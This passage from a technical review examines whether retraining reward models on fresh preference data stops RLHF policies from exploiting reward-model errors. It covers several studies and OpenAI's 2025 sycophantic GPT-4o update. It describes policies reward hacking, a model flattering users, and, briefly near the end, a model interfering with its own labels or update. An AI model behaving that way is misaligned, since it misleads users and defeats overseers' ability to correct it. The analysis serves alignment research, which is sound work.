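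Baldo and colleagues also used the penalties as a list of the reward model's weaknesses, which they tried to train away in the counselling task. They built about 15,000 new pairs from responses generated during training. Each pair contained two responses to the same prompt. The rejected response triggered at least one penalty, while the preferred response triggered none and scored above the 75th percentile under the original reward model. They added these pairs to the original 30,000 or so, retrained the reward model, and trained a policy against it.

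The MindEval score again rose and then fell while the learned reward kept climbing. Most of the bad habits the penalty writer found in this run were new. This change is probably more than chance variation in what the penalty writer noticed, because the habits partly matched the first list in a separate experiment that used the original reward model on longer conversations. Retraining seems to have closed some known loopholes, and the policy learned to exploit others. Ordinary accuracy tests would not have revealed either change, since the original reward model was right on 78.48 percent of test pairs and the retrained one on 78.61 percent.

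This fits the idea of a recurring cycle, but it is not a full test of retraining on fresh human judgements. The labels came from a list of known faults and the old reward model's scores, not from psychologists comparing the new responses. A response with an unlisted fault could therefore enter the new data as "preferred", even though human readers might have objected to it. There was also only one round of retraining, whereas in Wolf and colleagues' experiments the gap kept narrowing for about three rounds.

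### Does a repaired reward stay repaired?

A reward model can work well for the policy trained alongside it and still score other behavior incorrectly. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) showed this with a simulated running robot in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. They learned a reward from comparisons collected online, froze it, and used it to train new policies from scratch. The more the original policy trained between batches of labels, the better it performed and the worse the new policies did, even though the number of comparisons stayed the same.

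The longer-trained policies had produced mostly good runs, so the comparisons contained little information about how to get from bad behavior to good. McKinney and colleagues suspect that the reward model overfitted to the good runs, though the effect did not clearly appear in their simpler grid environments. If they are right, fresh data should supplement old data rather than replace it. This is consistent with the language-model experiments, where pooling data had an advantage. In those experiments, every restart from the reference policy also depends on the reward model scoring ordinary responses correctly.

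In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) checked for the same fragility. They began with hand-written rewards that had known flaws. One rewarded high average traffic speed, which self-driving cars learned to achieve by blocking a highway on-ramp. In each round, simulated labels compared the latest policy's behavior with a fixed reference policy's, and the method fitted a correction to the reward using all the comparisons so far. Always including the reference policy seems to have helped, since learning was less stable in several tasks when half the pairs came entirely from the latest policy.

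New policies trained from scratch on the repaired rewards performed close to the best possible level in traffic control, pandemic policy and insulin dosing. The researchers then trained these policies for longer than any policy had trained during the repair. Performance held or improved in traffic control and pandemic policy, but eventually deteriorated in insulin dosing.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also prove that once the policy stops changing between rounds, it performs at least as well as the reference policy. The proof assumes error-free labels and a policy that fully optimizes the repaired reward. Real training doesn't fully optimize it, so a policy can appear to have stopped changing when further optimization would still change it, and the insulin policy may have moved into behavior that no comparison had covered. They advise training a new policy for only as many steps as the repair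 used.

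## What must hold for fresh preference data to remove overoptimization?

In theory, fresh preference data can remove overoptimization, and the proven bounds on how much data this takes are fairly reassuring. But the proofs hold only if the labels are right, the model can represent what people want, and each round brings enough data to expose the errors that matter. All of these assumptions are hard to meet when training a language model. In a deployed product, developers must also be able to tolerate the mistakes the model makes before its next update.

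### What the proofs guarantee

Xiong and colleagues proved the result that most directly supports the reply, and Dong and colleagues restate it as the theoretical basis for their recipe. Let $\epsilon$ be the acceptable shortfall from the best possible value of the KL-penalized objective, and let $d_e$ measure the problem's complexity. With about $d_e/\epsilon^2$ comparisons per round, at least one of the first $d_e$ or so policies will be within $\epsilon$ of that best value. If the true reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features of a response, $d_e$ is $d$. With 100 features and $\epsilon = 0.1$, that means roughly 100 rounds of 10,000 comparisons each, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

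The theorem requires a learner that explores, but the recipe replaces exploration with best-and-worst sampling. In the theoretical version, the policy that explores uncertain responses may move away from the policy that exploits past data only as far as the expected information justifies. Dong and colleagues argue that the guarantee still holds if both policies are chosen to maximize the uncertainty between them. But their recipe picks responses by reward score, and a high-scoring response need not be unfamiliar. The theorem also assumes that labels come from the true preferences, whereas the recipe takes them from a fixed reward model.

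The more recent *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) studies plain on-policy DPO, which draws every new pair from the current policy without deliberate exploration. Its explanation is based on coverage, meaning how well the sampled responses represent those that the best policy would give. The paper measures coverage with a coefficient $C$. The sampled responses must vary in each feature at least $1/C$ times as much as the best policy's responses do. A value of 1 is ideal, and larger values are worse.

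Suppose the current policy's parameters lie within a distance $r_k$ of the best policy's, and let $C(r_k)$ be the worst coefficient for any policy that close. After a round with $n$ comparisons, the new distance satisfies roughly

$$r_{k+1}^2 \propto \frac{C(r_k)}{n}$$

A better policy produces more informative data, which produces a better policy again. Offline training keeps sampling from the starting policy, so its coverage never improves. If $R$ bounds the distance from the starting policy to the best one, and $\epsilon$ is now the distance that remains at the end, the total numbers of comparisons are about

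$$n_{\text{offline}} \gtrsim \frac{C(R)}{\epsilon^2}, \qquad n_{\text{on-policy}} \approx \max\left(\frac{R^2}{\epsilon^2},\; C(R)\ln\frac{R}{\epsilon}\right)$$

The offline formula therefore multiplies the coverage coefficient by $1/\epsilon^2$, while the on-policy formula multiplies it only by a logarithm. At $\epsilon = 0.01$, $1/\epsilon^2$ is 10,000 and $\ln(1/\epsilon)$ is about 4.6. The on-policy total also includes $R^2/\epsilon^2$, so going online does not reduce the number of comparisons by the full ratio of these two factors. With $R = 14$ and a coefficient of 1.2 million, for example, the formulas give about 12 billion comparisons offline and 9 million on-policy. If the starting data already cover the best policy's responses well, the formulas predict little or no advantage from going online.

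On-policy training did better in the experiments, as the theory predicts. On a summarization task, Kim and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter policy for five on-policy rounds and compared it with off-policy DPO, which made five passes over the first round's pairs. Averaged over five runs, the on-policy version improved much more, while the off-policy version stopped improving early and then declined. This baseline is fairer than the one in the RLHF Workflow paper because both versions share a starting model, prompts and labeller, although the on-policy version trains on five times as many pairs. In a chat experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model, the AlpacaEval-2 score rose from 39.8 after one on-policy round to 45.4 after three, compared with 41.3 after three passes of off-policy training.

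Fixed reward models supplied the labels in both experiments, so the results support fresh sampling but do not test reward-model retraining. Kim and colleagues state that their proof assumes exact labels, and that with a faulty labeller the policy converges to the faulty preferences. They also assume that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the class of policies they train contains the best policy exactly, and that each batch is larger than roughly $C(R)$. Their analysis can be extended to a class that only approximates the best policy, but this adds an error that more data will not remove.

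### Errors too rare to find

The batch-size condition depends on how strongly training optimizes the reward. The earlier example had a good response A and an overrated response B. Now suppose there is also a response C, which the reference policy produces once in 100,000 responses. Its true reward is 0, but the reward model scores it at 2. After a round of fresh labels corrects the score for B, what happens next depends on the KL coefficient $\eta$.

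| $\eta$ | Share of C after training | Expected true reward | A–C comparisons in 1,000 fresh pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.15% | 0.998 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 18% | 0.82 | about 300 |
| 0.08 | 73% | 0.27 | about 390 |

At $\eta = 0.2$, the error has little effect, and 1,000 new pairs contain only three comparisons relevant to it. People would choose C over A about 27 percent of the time, so three labels could easily favor the wrong response. A developer could reasonably conclude that the reward model was fixed. If the developer then lowers $\eta$ to 0.08, C becomes the most common response.

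In general, a response that the reward model scores one point above A overtakes A once its reference probability, relative to A's, exceeds $e^{-1/\eta}$. That threshold is about 1 in 150 at $\eta = 0.2$ and 1 in 270,000 at $\eta = 0.08$. Halving $\eta$ squares the threshold, so a modest increase in optimization can bring in errors that are orders of magnitude rarer. The same effect appears in Kim and colleagues' theory, where $C(R)$ grows like $e^R$ in the worst case and $R$ is proportional to $1/\eta$ when rewards have a fixed range. A batch that was large enough at one penalty may therefore be far too small at a weaker one.

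Optimization also gets stronger, even at a fixed $\eta$, if each round measures KL divergence from the previous round's policy, the variant that would take B above 99 percent. Three such rounds with the same reward have the same effect as one round at a third of the coefficient, enough to bring an uncorrected C to 97 percent at $\eta = 0.2$. Kim and colleagues warn against this design for DPO and tested it with REBEL, a method that trains the policy to match differences in reward. REBEL's AlpacaEval-2 score peaked at 43.8 after three rounds and slipped to 42.9 after five, a small drop where the theory predicted one. A version that subtracted the reward already built into the policy kept improving, to 44.1.

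Another round of labels can correct C once it becomes common. At $\eta = 0.08$, a batch of 1,000 pairs would be enough. The disagreement is about how many errors like C remain. Xiong and colleagues' theorem supports an optimistic answer, because $d_e$ roughly counts the independent things to learn. If 100 features determine the reward, correcting C also corrects every response that shares its misjudged features, and the errors eventually run out. For a large neural network, nobody knows whether $d_e$ is small enough for this to happen in practice. Wolf and colleagues' experiments still showed some overoptimization after four rounds, but four rounds are too few to show whether the errors would eventually run out.

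Deliberate exploration would help with C in particular, because a learner that sought out unfamiliar responses would sample C, which no comparison had included. Kim and colleagues propose a version that seems practical, in which half of each batch comes from the current policy and half from a fixed set of responses chosen to be as informative as possible. They prove that it needs only two rounds, whatever the starting coverage. But choosing that set requires solving an optimization problem over the possible responses to every prompt, and they did not try the method on a language model.

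Pairing the best and worst of eight samples, as the recipe does, amplifies an error under a fixed labeller, but it could also help people find the error if they judged the pairs. At $\eta = 0.2$, two samples include both A and C about 0.3 percent of the time, and eight samples do so about 1.2 percent of the time. In each of those cases the reward model would rank C first, so a human judge would see it.

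### When the reward model cannot keep up

If a reward model cannot represent preferences exactly, even accurate and plentiful labels only give it an approximation fitted to the current policy's responses. The next policy may exploit the errors in that approximation. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) argue in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* that ordinary iterative training can remain stuck with this problem because it does not account for its effect on the next reward model.

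They treat the policy as moving first and the reward model as responding. A policy optimizer that took the response into account would maximize

$$\tilde r(x,a) = r(x,a) + \langle \bar g,\, I(x,a)\rangle$$

$I(x,a)$ is the change in the reward model's parameters if response $a$ had slightly more weight in its training data. The vector $\bar g$ is the direction of parameter change that most increases the average score of the policy's responses. Their product, the steering term, is positive for responses that would raise future scores and negative for those that would lower them.

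Computing this exactly is impractical for a large model, so Gauthier and colleagues approximate it by looking only at how a response affects its own score. When the reward model learns from true rewards, the steering term becomes

$$-\big(r(x,a) - r^*(x,a)\big)\,\|\nabla r(x,a)\|^2$$

where the last factor measures how easily retraining changes the score. This lowers the reward of overrated responses and raises that of underrated ones. Standard training leaves the term out, so it pursues the reward model's errors as eagerly as real quality. By the time retraining corrects an overrated response, the policy may have moved on to others that the data hardly cover.

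The approximation makes the steering term look more benign than it is. The exact term favors any response that would raise future scores, whether or not the increase is deserved. If flattering answers lead people to give more generous labels, an optimizer that accounts for this effect would produce more flattery. The correction is useful when the labels are accurate, which the proofs already assume.

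Gauthier and colleagues first tested the idea in a simulation where they knew the true reward. The reward model was a small network with two layers of 32 units, trained on the 50 most recent samples. Standard iteration moved toward the best action and then drifted away, while the corrected version reached it. But their follow-up tests weaken the case for the correction. Standard iteration largely avoided this failure with layers of 256 units, and it came close to the best action with the original network when training kept all past data. Increasing the number of retained samples from 1 to 500 did not reliably help. The benefit of keeping all the data is consistent with the results of Wolf and colleagues, whose best design pooled the comparisons from every round.

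They then trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model for 500 steps, with one prompt per step. At each step, the policy wrote eight short responses, and training reinforced the one with the highest score, with or without a correction. A frozen Llama model stood in for human preferences. A separate model, Qwen3.5-9B, compared the trained policies' answers on TruthfulQA's 817 questions.

| Correction, compared with standard iteration | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
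|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the simulated human's preferences | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Uses only changes in the reward model's scores | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |

The 63.2 percent figure is hard to interpret because that correction queries the simulated human about every candidate response, which a reward model is meant to make unnecessary. The extra information could explain much of the gain. The other correction would be usable in practice, but its advantage is slight, with a one-sided $p$-value of 0.029, or about 0.057 in a two-sided test. Both results come from a single training seed and a reward model with only its last layer trainable. Given the effect of extra capacity in the simulation, a fully trainable reward model might have narrowed the gap.

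Even a reward model with enough capacity may never settle down. Wolf and colleagues connect iterated RLHF to performative prediction, the study of models whose use changes the data they must predict. A reward model is "performatively stable" if optimizing a policy against it and then retraining on that policy's responses gives back the same reward model. Repeated retraining converges quickly to a unique stable point under three conditions:

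- The training loss is smooth.
- The loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward in every direction and so has a single minimum.
- A small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's responses.

Neural networks generally violate the convexity condition. Gauthier and colleagues, whose derivation also relies on it, checked it at 81 points during a simulated run, and it failed at all of them. Wolf and colleagues expect the condition on the policy's responses to fail too, because optimization can turn a slight change in reward into a very different policy. In the example, raising C's learned reward from 1.8 to 2.0 raises its share from 18 percent to 73 percent at $\eta = 0.08$. At $\eta = 0.2$, the same change raises the share only from 0.06 to 0.15 percent, so a stronger KL penalty should make retraining more stable. If these conditions fail, retraining may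 still converge, but fast convergence is no longer guaranteed.

### Errors that the labellers share

More labels reduce random error, but they cannot correct a mistake that most labellers make. If people consistently prefer a flattering response to a better one, a reward model that ranks the flattering response higher has learned their preferences correctly, and every new round of labels will confirm that ranking. Gold-model experiments cannot detect this failure, because their measure of quality is whatever the simulated labeller prefers.

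In April 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It also says that user feedback sometimes favors agreeable answers. OpenAI had initially explained that it "focused too much on short-term feedback" (*Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 2025).

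Ratings from people using the product are about as fresh as preference data can be, yet they seem to have made the model more sycophantic. The episode was not a controlled test of online iterative RLHF, and OpenAI does not say how much of the problem came from the ratings. The checks before release also relied partly on user approval. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model, as one would expect if its fault was pleasing them too much. Some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model because of the positive user results.

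A different kind of judgement, such as experts applying written standards or users saying weeks later whether the advice had helped, could have caught the problem. Collecting the same thumbs-up ratings more often probably would not have. User feedback was still of some use after the release, when it was among the signals OpenAI monitored, and within two days the company had concluded that something was wrong.

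### Mistakes before the next update

OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday, began withdrawing it the following Monday, and finished about a day later. In most conversations, a few days of excessive flattery is tolerable if it exposes an error. But restoring the old model does not undo an impulsive decision that someone made on the new one's advice. Even if retraining eventually corrects every error, its value depends on how much harm those errors do in the meantime.

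Online learning theory offers an estimate of that harm. Let $\rho$ be the most harm a single response can do, $k$ the number of responses the model gives before new data can affect it, and $T$ the total number of responses. If the training objective is correct and the loss is convex, gradient descent can keep the model's total shortfall relative to a well-behaved model within about $\rho k\sqrt{T}$, or $\rho k/\sqrt{T}$ per response on average. With an update every 10,000 responses, this average bound is about a tenth of $\rho$ after 10 billion responses and a hundredth after a trillion, ignoring constants. Neural-network losses are not convex, so for language models the bound is plausible but unproven.

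When $\rho$ is small, distribution shift is temporary because the next round of labels corrects it. Online iterative RLHF works best in this setting, which includes most training before release, since labellers see the bad responses and users do not. When one response can do severe and irreversible damage, a low average is not enough, and the reward model has to be right about responses it has never seen. Retraining also fails if the model can interfere with the labels or the update itself. Even small harms can accumulate if people cannot recognize them, because their labels will not reflect those harms and the next round will not correct them.
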